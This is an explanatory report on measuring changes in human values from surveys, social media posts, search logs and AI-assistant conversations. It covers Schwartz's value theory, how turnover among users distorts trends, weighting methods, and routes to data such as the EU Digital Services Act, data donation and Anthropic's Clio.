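# Measuring Changes in Human Values from Social Media, Search Logs and AI Conversations

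## Human values, value change and digital traces

Human values are broad goals or principles, such as security, independence or care for others, that guide a person's choices across many situations. Social scientists have measured them with questionnaires for decades, and international surveys have tracked them in dozens of countries since 1981. Online services have since provided a second kind of evidence, the digital traces people leave in posts, search queries and messages to AI assistants. Several research groups now infer values from these traces, and some hope to track changes in values more often and in more people than surveys allow. But values change slowly, so any method that tracks them has to detect small changes.

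### What counts as a value

The most widely used definition of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates it, describing basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Values differ from attitudes because they apply across situations, while attitudes are evaluations of a particular thing, such as a politician, a tax or nuclear power. Preferences, such as tea over coffee, can be narrower still and need not involve any principle. Moods differ from values because they pass within hours or days and don't set goals.

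The relative importance of values matters because nearly everyone approves of both safety and freedom, but people differ over which should give way when the two conflict. Value change therefore means a lasting shift in how a person or population prioritizes values.

Values and attitudes are easy to confuse because they are connected. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey, which is conducted by interview every two years. Respondents who gave priority to conformity and tradition were less likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave priority to universalism or hedonism were more likely to agree. But a new law or a friend's experience can also change someone's attitude without changing their underlying priorities, so a shift in opinion on one issue is weak evidence of value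 change.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The 2012 paper divides the same range of values into nineteen narrower ones.

| Higher-order group | Original value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
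| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
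| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

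Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Adjacent values share a motivation, and one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A person who leaves a steady job to learn a new trade abroad acts on openness to change. Someone who turns down the same chance in order to stay near family and keep a safe pension acts on conservation, the opposite group. Working every weekend to win a promotion serves self-enhancement, while spending those weekends driving a sick neighbour to hospital serves its opposite, self-transcendence.

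Schwartz and colleagues tested the refined list on 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them students, and could tell the nineteen values apart statistically. They still regard the circle as a continuum, with borders between values drawn partly for convenience. This suggests that neighbouring values will be harder to separate than opposing ones when labelling text. The circle also provides a rough check on apparent change. If security gains priority, some value on the opposite side should lose it. If all ten values seem to rise together in a body of text, a change in the texts' length or seriousness is a likelier explanation than a change in priorities.

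### How questionnaires and the world map work

Many people find it hard to rate abstract words such as "power" or "tradition", so the European Social Survey uses short portraits of other people. One describes a person who wants to be very successful and hopes for recognition. The respondent picks one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The scale has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

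To score the answers, researchers first reverse the scale so that a high number means high importance. They then average the items for each value and, for most comparisons, subtract the respondent's average over all 21 items:

centred score = mean of the value's items − mean of all items

Suppose Anna rates both security portraits 5 but averages 4.8 over the whole scale, while Ben rates them 4 and averages 3.2. Anna's raw score is higher, but centring, which subtracts each person's average, gives her 0.2 and Ben 0.8, so security ranks higher among Ben's priorities. GESIS, the German social-science institute that documents the scale, recommends centring because the relative importance of values underlies attitudes and behaviour. Text has no such baseline because people don't have to post about all ten values, so a researcher has to decide what to compare a count of security posts with.

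The World Values Survey covers far more of the world and uses a different framework. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced its questions to two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which centre on tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

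Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, rebuild this map from ten indicators, including national pride, the qualities people want children to learn, and the national goals they would put first. They express each answer as the number of standard deviations from the average of all respondents, align the items in the same direction, and average those for each dimension to give each country two coordinates. Some indicators, such as how justifiable people consider a given act, would count as attitudes under Schwartz's definition, so a country can move on the map while its scores on Schwartz's scale barely change.

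### How fast values move

Surveys show that values have changed over decades, and in different directions in different countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the first Australian survey to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Differences between countries widened on 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply on those about tolerance and individual freedom.

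The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity moving towards secular and self-expression values, and *Cultures and Persons* reports Welzel's finding that closely related "emancipative" values rose in almost all the nations studied. These accounts can be reconciled with divergence fairly easily, since countries that move in the same direction at different speeds also drift apart. Still, Jackson and Medvedev found that the averages for Asia and Africa changed little on the questions that diverged most, and the Pakistani figures moved in the opposite direction.

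The Australian fall averages about half a percentage point a year over four decades. This is one of the more striking changes on record, but it concerns a single question, and broad values seem to change less. *Trends in value priorities across Western Europe* (Mentus, 2024) tracked Schwartz's values through ten rounds of the European Social Survey in 12 countries, with more than 240,000 respondents. Between 2002 and 2020, tradition and stimulation showed no significant trend, and benevolence, universalism, self-direction and hedonism rose only weakly.

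Value change can also reverse direction. Daryani and colleagues tracked 40 countries' positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map between about 1999 and 2023. Ten moved in a fairly consistent direction, four barely moved, and six reversed direction (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe). For the other twenty, the data were insufficient to determine the shape of the path, although most national samples had a thousand or more respondents. Vietnam also seemed to reverse, but its path was almost straight when the researchers recalculated it with a separate set of indices, so the apparent reversal came from the choice of questions.

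Crises can change values temporarily. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, Verkasalo and colleagues found that security became more important to young Finns after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon fell back to its earlier level. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* found that values lost importance among Slovenian business students during the 2020 lockdown, then returned close to their earlier strength or exceeded it. Neither episode counts as lasting value change, but a study that ended during one could easily have reported it as such.

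A trace study may have to detect small changes. If the share of messages expressing some value changed as fast as Australian views on obedience, two years of data would contain a shift of about one percentage point, though text may not change at the same pace as survey answers.

### People, generations and populations

A population's average values can change even if no individual's values do. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed a panel of 1,599 Dutch adults, who answered the same value questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. Younger generations valued hedonism much more than older ones did, but its importance did not change within any generation over the twelve years. If that pattern holds, the average importance of hedonism in the Netherlands will rise simply because younger people replace older ones.

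The importance of stimulation, by contrast, fell among Millennials by about 0.05 points a year on the study's centred scale. Over twelve years, that decline adds up to nearly two-thirds of the 2008 gap between them and the oldest generation. The estimate is based on 106 Millennials and a single question about wanting an exciting life, so it should be treated with some caution.

The same panel shows how noisy individual measurements are. When the researchers ranked people by the importance they gave a value, the ranks in 2008 and 2020 correlated at 0.44 on average. Much of this apparent instability is probably measurement error or passing circumstance, because the correlation was only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and few people can have changed their priorities much in a year. Each person's own ordering of values was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.61 over the twelve years.

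Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels covering 18 and 26 years. People's values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. As people aged, conservation and self-transcendence became more important to them and self-enhancement became less important.

A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these processes. If older respondents value tradition more, the reason may be their age or the period in which they grew up. Repeated surveys with fresh samples show whether the population's values have changed, but not which individuals changed. Panels can show that, but they lose participants. The Dutch study kept only 24% of its original respondents, and those who stayed were older on average than the original group. Trace data have a related problem with composition effects, where an average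 changes because different people have joined or left the service.

### What digital traces add

The long gaps between surveys are the clearest reason to use other sources of data. The European Values Study runs a round every nine years, according to its *About EVS*. In the combined data of that study and the World Values Survey, a wave lasts 5.43 years on average, according to the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* (2026). A shock like the one in Finland could begin and end between two waves. Digital traces are dated, often to the second, so a researcher can examine the weeks before and after an event.

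Researchers can use social media to study values on a large scale and in past years. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, labelled Schwartz's values in millions of posts and comments from 11,616 communities on the discussion site Reddit. By comparison, the 2012 round of the European Social Survey reached 54,673 people. Where old posts survive, researchers can also study years in which no survey asked the relevant question. However, Borenstein and colleagues used material from eight months of 2022, so their results compare communities at roughly one moment and do not show change over time. They present the method as a complement to surveys.

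People search without an audience of friends or followers, and they may type things they would not tell an interviewer. But queries are short, which makes the motives behind them hard to infer. Someone who searches for "home alarm" may want security or may be writing a school essay about burglary. Conversations with AI assistants are often longer, and users explain what they want, what they fear and which options they are weighing. This context makes their values easier to infer, but the record is short because such assistants reached a mass public only in late 2022. The assistant's replies also influence what users say next.

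In all three sources, people write for their own purposes. This avoids some effects of survey wording, but the researcher does not know why a subject came up.

### Held, stated and expressed values

A held value is one that guides a person's choices. Maria, for example, takes a permanent job over a better-paid contract because she chooses security whenever it conflicts with money. A stated value is one a person claims when asked, as in "A secure life is very important to me." An expressed value is one a text appeals to, whether or not its author holds it. "Pass this bill, because every family deserves to feel safe" expresses security even if the lobbyist who wrote it does not care about safety.

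Questionnaires record stated values, from which researchers infer held values with some support from behaviour. Digital traces mostly record expressed values, which can differ widely from held ones. Borenstein and colleagues list both an atheist forum and a religious forum among the communities where tradition appears most strongly, because both discuss it constantly. They needed a second classifier to judge whether a text favours or opposes the value. Even a correct judgement describes only the text, and inferring the author's own priorities requires separate evidence, such as the same person's questionnaire answers.

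### Why systems that learn values need a time dimension

Some software already acts on measured values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) reordered people's feeds on X according to the values each person had chosen or had reported in a questionnaire. Over time, a system like this may keep ranking posts by priorities the user has since dropped, or it may adjust to a bad week as if it were a lasting change in outlook.

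Language models show the first problem at the country level. Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models to estimate how each country's population would answer the survey questions. The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, but their answers best matched survey waves from, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the most recent one. For countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical movement, even when the prompt named the year. They also recovered few reversals. Under the stricter test, which required both a sharp turn and enough distance travelled, they succeeded in four of 24 cases.

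## Choosing whose change to measure

Before collecting data, a researcher has to decide whose change to measure. The main options are a fixed set of individuals, the users of a platform at each point in time, and a national population. Software that reorders one person's feed, for example, has to follow that person's priorities, whereas a language model's estimates for Japan or Jordan concern the whole country, including people who never post.

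The same posts can support different conclusions about a forum and about the country its members live in. If students replace the forum's older members, its average values may shift while the country's stay much the same. The country may also become more concerned with security while the forum's average stays flat, because the forum's most cautious members keep leaving.

### Separating change from turnover

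The average for a group depends on the averages of its subgroups and on the size of each subgroup. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that separates these two influences. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out for outcomes that are either present or absent, which suits a text that either expresses a value or doesn't. Applied to values, it has two parts:

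change within subgroups = sum over subgroups of (average share × change in prevalence)

composition effect = sum over subgroups of (average prevalence × change in share)

Prevalence here means the percentage of a subgroup's texts that express the value, and each average is the mean of the two periods' numbers. The parts add up exactly to the change in the overall figure.

Suppose that early users of a service express some value in 60% of their texts and newcomers express it in 40%, and that everyone writes equally often. While newcomers make up 20% of users, the overall prevalence is

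0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Newcomers then grow to 60% of users:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

The average has fallen by eight points though nobody has changed. In Kitagawa's terms, the change within subgroups is zero, and the composition effect is −0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or −8 points.

Now suppose that everyone also comes to care more about the value, so that early users express it in 65% of texts and newcomers in 45%. The later average becomes 53%, still three points lower than at the start. The formula gives +5 points for change within subgroups and −8 for change in composition. Anyone who looked only at the total would get the direction wrong for both groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

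As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the formula needs only the subgroups' shares and rates, so a company could publish those figures without releasing anyone's records. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a related formula for continuous change and apply it to figures such as the crude death rate, which can rise in an ageing country even while the risk of death falls at every age.

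The result depends on which subgroups the researcher chooses. If the early users who left had different values from those who stayed, grouping users by when they joined will count some of the effect of turnover as change within the early group.

### Newcomers and leavers on Reddit

The paradox appears in 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014, which Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues analysed in *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016). The average comment became 20% shorter over those years, even though comments became longer in almost every group of users who joined in the same year. Comments by people who joined in 2008, for example, grew by about 16% by 2014. Later arrivals wrote shorter comments from the start, and there were so many of them that they lowered the overall average. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that people were putting in less effort.

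Even among users who joined in the same year, an average can change because some of them leave. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average number of posts per active user rose over time within each year's intake. When they divided each intake by how long its members stayed, they found that the people who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning, and the average rose because less active users left. Comment length increased both among users who left early and among those who stayed longer, so departures alone did not explain that increase.

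Political activity is more closely related to values. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) placed 10,006 Reddit communities on a left-right scale based on the users they had in common, without using the text of comments. The proportion of political comments made in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

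To find out who caused the 2016 rise in polarization, the researchers grouped users by the year of their first political comment. The 2016 arrivals produced 38% of that year's political activity. If they had arrived with 2015's average level of polarization, the rise would have been less than half as large. Every group, including established users, became more polarized during 2016. But even at the peak, only 11.3% of users had moved at least one standard deviation towards the extremes within a year, compared with about 2% to 3% before 2016.

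Some of these "new" political users had been on Reddit for years. Someone who had only discussed games and then took up politics counts as a newcomer to political discussion, even though that person's interests have changed. So the same event can be a composition effect when the researcher studies political users and individual change when the researcher studies all Reddit users.

### Who joins and who writes most

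Chatbots have gained users quickly enough for composition effects to be large. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults who say they use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Adults under 30 were about eight times as likely to use it as those aged 65 and over in 2023, about six times in 2025, and about three times in 2026. Pew's 2026 question also asked about other chatbots, so the change from 2025 to 2026 is less certain, but the gap had already been narrowing. Older people tend to give more priority to conservation values, such as security and tradition, so an ageing user base could produce an apparent shift towards these values in chat logs even if no individual's values changed.

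Even among a platform's users, most write little and a few write a great deal, so a random sample of posts mainly represents frequent posters. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) used national election surveys with 7,449 post-election respondents in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered Republican voters among all users of Twitter, now X, in 2024. But when Törnberg weighted users by how often they said they posted about politics, a Democratic lead of roughly 45 percentage points in 2020 became a modest Republican lead in 2024. The exact size of this swing is uncertain because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into approximate numbers of posts. Still, if the two parties' supporters appeal to a value at different rates, its prevalence in X posts could have shifted considerably over those four years even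 if nobody's priorities changed.

Averaging each person's texts first, and then averaging across people, gives every user equal weight and so reduces the influence of heavy posters. The result describes the people who write on the platform, whereas an average over all posts describes what its readers encounter. Neither average covers people who have left or never joined. Törnberg found that the share of Americans using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about seven among those under 30.

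### The Bing Copilot study

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested whether trends in AI conversations come from individuals changing or from turnover among users. They used conversations from the English-language interface of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an AI assistant, between January and September 2024. They excluded everyone who had used the service in the first three months, so the remaining users were probably new to it. They drew two samples from these remaining users.

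Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples of Copilot conversations. The first followed individuals. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. To include more of them, the researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 49, plus a group of similar size active on 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users with 812,650 conversations. The second sample, meant to represent the user population, contained about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September, 175,061 in all.

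The researchers counted messages and measured sentence length. They also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each conversation's purpose, its subject, and whether the assistant completed the task. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

The population changed a good deal in six months. Messages per conversation and sentence length both rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed much less. Their sentences became 6% to 10% more complex, and their task completion rose by at most 2%. The clearest change was that they pursued roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. Moderately active users even sent fewer messages per conversation over time, although the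 population average rose.

Overall, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that changes in the population as a whole were about three times as large as changes within individuals, and that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes within individuals. Heavy users wrote longer sentences and did more professional work with the assistant from their earliest conversations, so practice alone does not explain these habits.

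The evidence that new users drove the trends comes from people active on only one to four days, who had little time to change. Among them, those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the population trend. This comparison matters because the population sample excluded all previous users, so it began with only new users and then accumulated regulars. That alone could have made the average conversation look more like a heavy user's. The comparison suggests that later newcomers really did differ from earlier ones, but it does not show how much of the trend the accumulation of regulars explains.

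The averages could also hide people who moved in opposite directions, and six months is a short time. The completion measure is weak because two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test set, and the model seemed to detect whether the user had a concrete task at all rather than whether the task was completed.

The study measured tasks and language, not values. A person can keep asking for recipes in the same style while their priorities change, so persistent habits are not evidence of stable values. The result is still relevant because the mix of tasks affects which values appear in a text. Cover letters tend to appeal to achievement, while a request to find a website rarely expresses any value. A value classifier applied to these logs might well have found more expressed values by September simply because newer users made more writing requests.

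### WildChat's unusual users

Microsoft's logs are private, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public set of conversations with GPT models. Its creators gave people free access to the models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in exchange for consent to release their conversations. Researchers have used WildChat for many purposes, including testing whether people's messages are losing diversity.

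WildChat's users differ from Copilot's. Even WildChat's least active group devoted 14.5% of conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for Copilot's least active group. Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much the mix of purposes differed between the two datasets, with zero meaning identical mixes. WildChat scored 0.34 against Copilot's light users and 0.26 against its heavy users, so it was closer to the heavy users but still not very close. Some trends also differed, with requests for help with research and comparisons becoming more common on Copilot and less common in WildChat.

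Many WildChat records contain templated prompts rather than ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a prompt as templated if its first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations, and 39% of the dataset met that definition. One template, which tells the model to play a character in a gaming chat group, appears about 200,000 times. If a classifier found a value in that text, one programmer's instructions could outweigh what thousands of people wrote. The most common templates mostly appeared in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left later data out of their main analysis. Removing templated prompts from the earlier data changed the trends little.

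WildChat also has few users who can be followed for long. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.6 million users, of whom nearly 95% had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They compared 300 of these with 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and met the same threshold. The donors exchanged more than twice as many turns per conversation and had been active for more than twice as long. Donors are a selected group too, however.

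WildChat's users resemble heavy Copilot users, even though many appear in the dataset only once. A likely explanation is that people who already used AI heavily elsewhere tried the free service once. Another is that the same person appeared many times under different identifiers, because WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which often changes.

### Following people or drawing new samples

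Hicke and Tomlinson used the two standard designs for studying change, a panel and a series of fresh samples known as repeated cross-sections. The cross-sections showed how much the service had changed, while individuals in the panel had changed little. The researchers needed both samples to trace the difference to newcomers.

According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, and most of the evidence covers intervals of three years or less. Long-running panels also tend to lose some groups faster than others. In the Dutch panel of Leijen and colleagues, the quarter of respondents who stayed throughout were older and slightly better educated than the original group. If young people whose lives were changing fastest were also the most likely to drop out, the remaining panel would make values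 look more stable than they were.

Dropout is harder to recognise in trace data than in a survey, where the organisation knows whom it contacted and who failed to answer. A researcher with platform data sees only that someone has stopped posting. Barbosa and colleagues point out that people often return to a site after long breaks, so the last post in a dataset may not mark a departure. Some users also delete their accounts. On Reddit, these users' comments all appeared under a shared "deleted" label, and the team removed them from the analysis. This makes sense when tracking users, but it can bias a comparison over time, because people who posted earlier have had longer to delete their accounts, and those who come to regret their views may be more likely to do so.

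Identifiers can merge two people into one user or split one person into several. Copilot's combination of logins and cookies is fairly reliable, but with internet addresses, a parent and a teenager who share a connection can look like one person whose priorities swing from week to week. Someone who moves house can look like one user leaving and another arriving, so a real change in that person's values would count as a composition effect. Reddit users sometimes create "throwaway" accounts for sensitive topics, and Waller and Anderson warn that these split one person's activity. This may be a serious loss when measuring values, because a throwaway account could hold the views that its owner keeps out of the main one.

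### Weighting users to match a population

To draw conclusions about a country from a platform's users, researchers usually weight the sample. In poststratification they divide people into groups, such as age bands, and give each person in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but 75% of a platform's users are. The younger users express security in 30% of their texts and the older users in 50%, so the unweighted average is 35%. To match the country's age split, each younger user gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67, and each older user a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2. The weighted average is 40%.

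A few years later, older people make up 40% of users because more have joined. If neither age group has changed, the unweighted average still rises to 38% because the mix of users is different, while the weighted average stays at 40%.

This works only if the older people who use the platform resemble those who don't. Suppose that at first 20 of every 100 older adults used it. The other 80 were more cautious and would have expressed security in 70% of their texts. Later, 20 of those 80 join. The average among older users rises from 50% to 60%, and the weighted estimate rises from 40% to 45%, again without anyone changing. If younger users are typical of their age group, the true national figure is 48% throughout. The later estimate is more accurate, but the improvement in coverage looks like a change in values. Further weighting by age would not help, because these people stayed away out of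 caution rather than because of their age.

A large sample does not prevent this. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official vaccination record for mid-2021. The larger, an online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, gave more precise estimates, but it overestimated uptake even after weighting, and its error averaged 37%. The smaller, with a median of 2,700 respondents, had an average error of 14%.

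Weighting can also go wrong for practical reasons. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) tried to predict health and life satisfaction in US counties from the language of about six million Twitter users. They compared the users in each county with census figures for age, gender, income and education. Standard weighting did not improve the predictions and often made them worse.

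They trace this to two problems. Some groups had so few users in a county that a handful of accounts received very large weights. Twitter also does not record most of these characteristics, so the team had to infer them from people's language. The inferred values varied too little, and inferred income correlated only 0.41 with reported income. The researchers corrected the spread of the inferred values, merged groups with few users and smoothed the remaining shares. Compared with no weighting, these steps together increased explained variance by an average of 17.8% across four outcomes.

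Those tests compared counties rather than years, so it is unclear how well the corrections would work for trends. In studies of values, the weights can also depend on the values being measured. For example, a program might infer that someone is older because they write about church and family, while a value classifier counts the same words as evidence of tradition. It is safer to use self-reported ages or, where these are missing, to limit the conclusion to the platform's users.

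## Obtaining the data within privacy limits

To separate individual change from turnover among users, a researcher needs dated texts written by the same people over months or years. Weighting users also requires facts such as their age. Records this detailed are intrusive, so companies and the law restrict access to them. What a researcher can see depends on how they obtain the data.

| Route | What the researcher sees | Can the researcher follow one person? |
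|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Posts with account names and dates | Yes, until the user leaves, deletes posts or changes account |
| Vetted access under EU law | Non-public data that a regulator approves | Only if the platform supplies individual records |
| Public chat collections | Full conversations, but few facts about users | For a small minority of users |
| Data donation | A person's stored history, often with survey answers | Yes, often over years |
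| Analysis inside an AI company | For outsiders, descriptions and sizes of groups | Company staff can, but outsiders so far cannot |

### Public posts and the Digital Services Act

Researchers have usually collected public posts through a platform's programming interface, which lets their software request posts in bulk. But the company can change the terms at any time. X and Reddit both restricted free bulk access in 2023, and such restrictions can end a long-running series of measurements.

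EU law now gives some researchers a right to platform data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to services that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. It requires them to give data to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against those risks. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to apply. Researchers ask the company directly for data that anyone can see on its site. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requires the company to provide access.

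In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine partly because the Act has no category for large AI services. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so researchers have had little or no time to test them on ChatGPT. Access to X is also unsettled. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

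The Act may not help much with research on values. A project on whether a platform's ranking system makes users more hostile to minorities could qualify as a study of systemic risk, but one that only tracks benevolence over ten years might not. The Act also never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. Monthly totals, for example, could show a trend in expressed values, but not whether the same people were posting throughout.

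### Public chat collections

Anyone can download WildChat's roughly 4.7 million conversations and read them in full, so other teams can check a value classifier's labels against the text. However, WildChat's users knew their conversations would become public, and Karnam and colleagues warn that this may have changed their behaviour. Someone with religious doubts, for example, might have discussed them elsewhere.

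Other collections have different weaknesses. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare language models, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues found in *Clio* that many of its prompts test what the models can or will do. ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension, so it shows isolated exchanges rather than each user's history. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* that ShareGPT's creators withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

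### Donating a ChatGPT history

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share with researchers. Karnam and colleagues used this right to build a dataset called InVivoGPT between July 2025 and January 2026.

The researchers recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Candidates needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants followed instructions on a donation website to request their data from OpenAI and upload them. The files contained account details, dated conversations, ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and any documents or images the person had uploaded or generated. The researchers did not collect the file of account details. Participants had to donate their conversations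 but could withhold the other files. They gave explicit consent and completed a survey. They received $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for the optional files.

The 300 donors supplied 138,231 conversations containing 825,672 exchanges, dated from December 2022 to January 2026. The average donor contributed 461 conversations and had been active for 714 days. This let the researchers study almost two years of a typical donor's use without waiting two years to collect it. Much of the text predates the study, so the donors almost certainly did not write it with researchers in mind.

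The donors were not typical of the population. Sixty-one per cent were men, 63% were under 35, and only four people were 65 or older. Thirty per cent paid for ChatGPT, and 60% preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. The activity requirement also excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and stopped using it. Everyone had agreed to share private conversations for a few dollars, so the most privacy-conscious users are probably missing, and weighting by age would not correct for their absence.

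Half the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply. They could probably take part because OpenAI also lets users not covered by the GDPR download their data. Researchers can rely less on this access, because a company can more easily stop offering downloads that the law does not require.

The greatest advantage of donation for research on values is that researchers can question the donors. The InVivoGPT survey covered demographics and chatbot use, but a similar study could add Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and compare the values people state with those their messages express. Repeating it a year later would show whether stated and expressed values change together.

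Karnam and colleagues store the donations on secure servers, do not share them with third parties, and will delete them within three years of the project's end. These rules protect the donors but prevent other teams from later applying a better value classifier to the same conversations.

### How Clio analyses conversations

AI companies hold far more conversations than any donation study could collect. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, built Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights) so that its researchers could study these conversations without reading them.

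Suppose a user asks how to pay for the care of her father, a retired vet, and names the village where he lives. Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, would process her conversation in four main steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Clio calls the answers "facets". The model has instructions to leave out private details, so the answer might be "advice on paying for a parent's care". Ordinary software handles simple facets, such as the number of messages.
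2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each list to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The daughter's question would probably join others about care for the elderly.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a language model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings.
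4. A language model checks each description and removes any that contain private information. In testing, the researchers used a scale from 1, which means the text could identify an individual, to 5, which means it contains no identifying details. They accepted a score of 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final group descriptions scored 3 or lower. Clio also assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right broad topic. This is weak evidence that it would recognise values accurately, because a conversation about elder care could express benevolence, tradition or just a wish to save money.

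In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the system for the first time. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received the descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the arrangement. For multiple-choice questions the system counts the answers, so a researcher could ask which of Schwartz's ten values a user appeals to.

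Such a question would need careful wording. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked for every user's attitude to running and might classify someone who wants book recommendations as disliking it, because reading is a stationary activity. A question about values could produce similar nonsense unless it allowed the answer "none". Outside researchers would struggle to notice these errors, because they cannot read the conversations. The teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat first, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

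### Why group results hide individual change

For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, using 250,000 conversations from one week, that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Data from a later week would show whether that share had risen, but not whether existing users had become more political or new users had joined.

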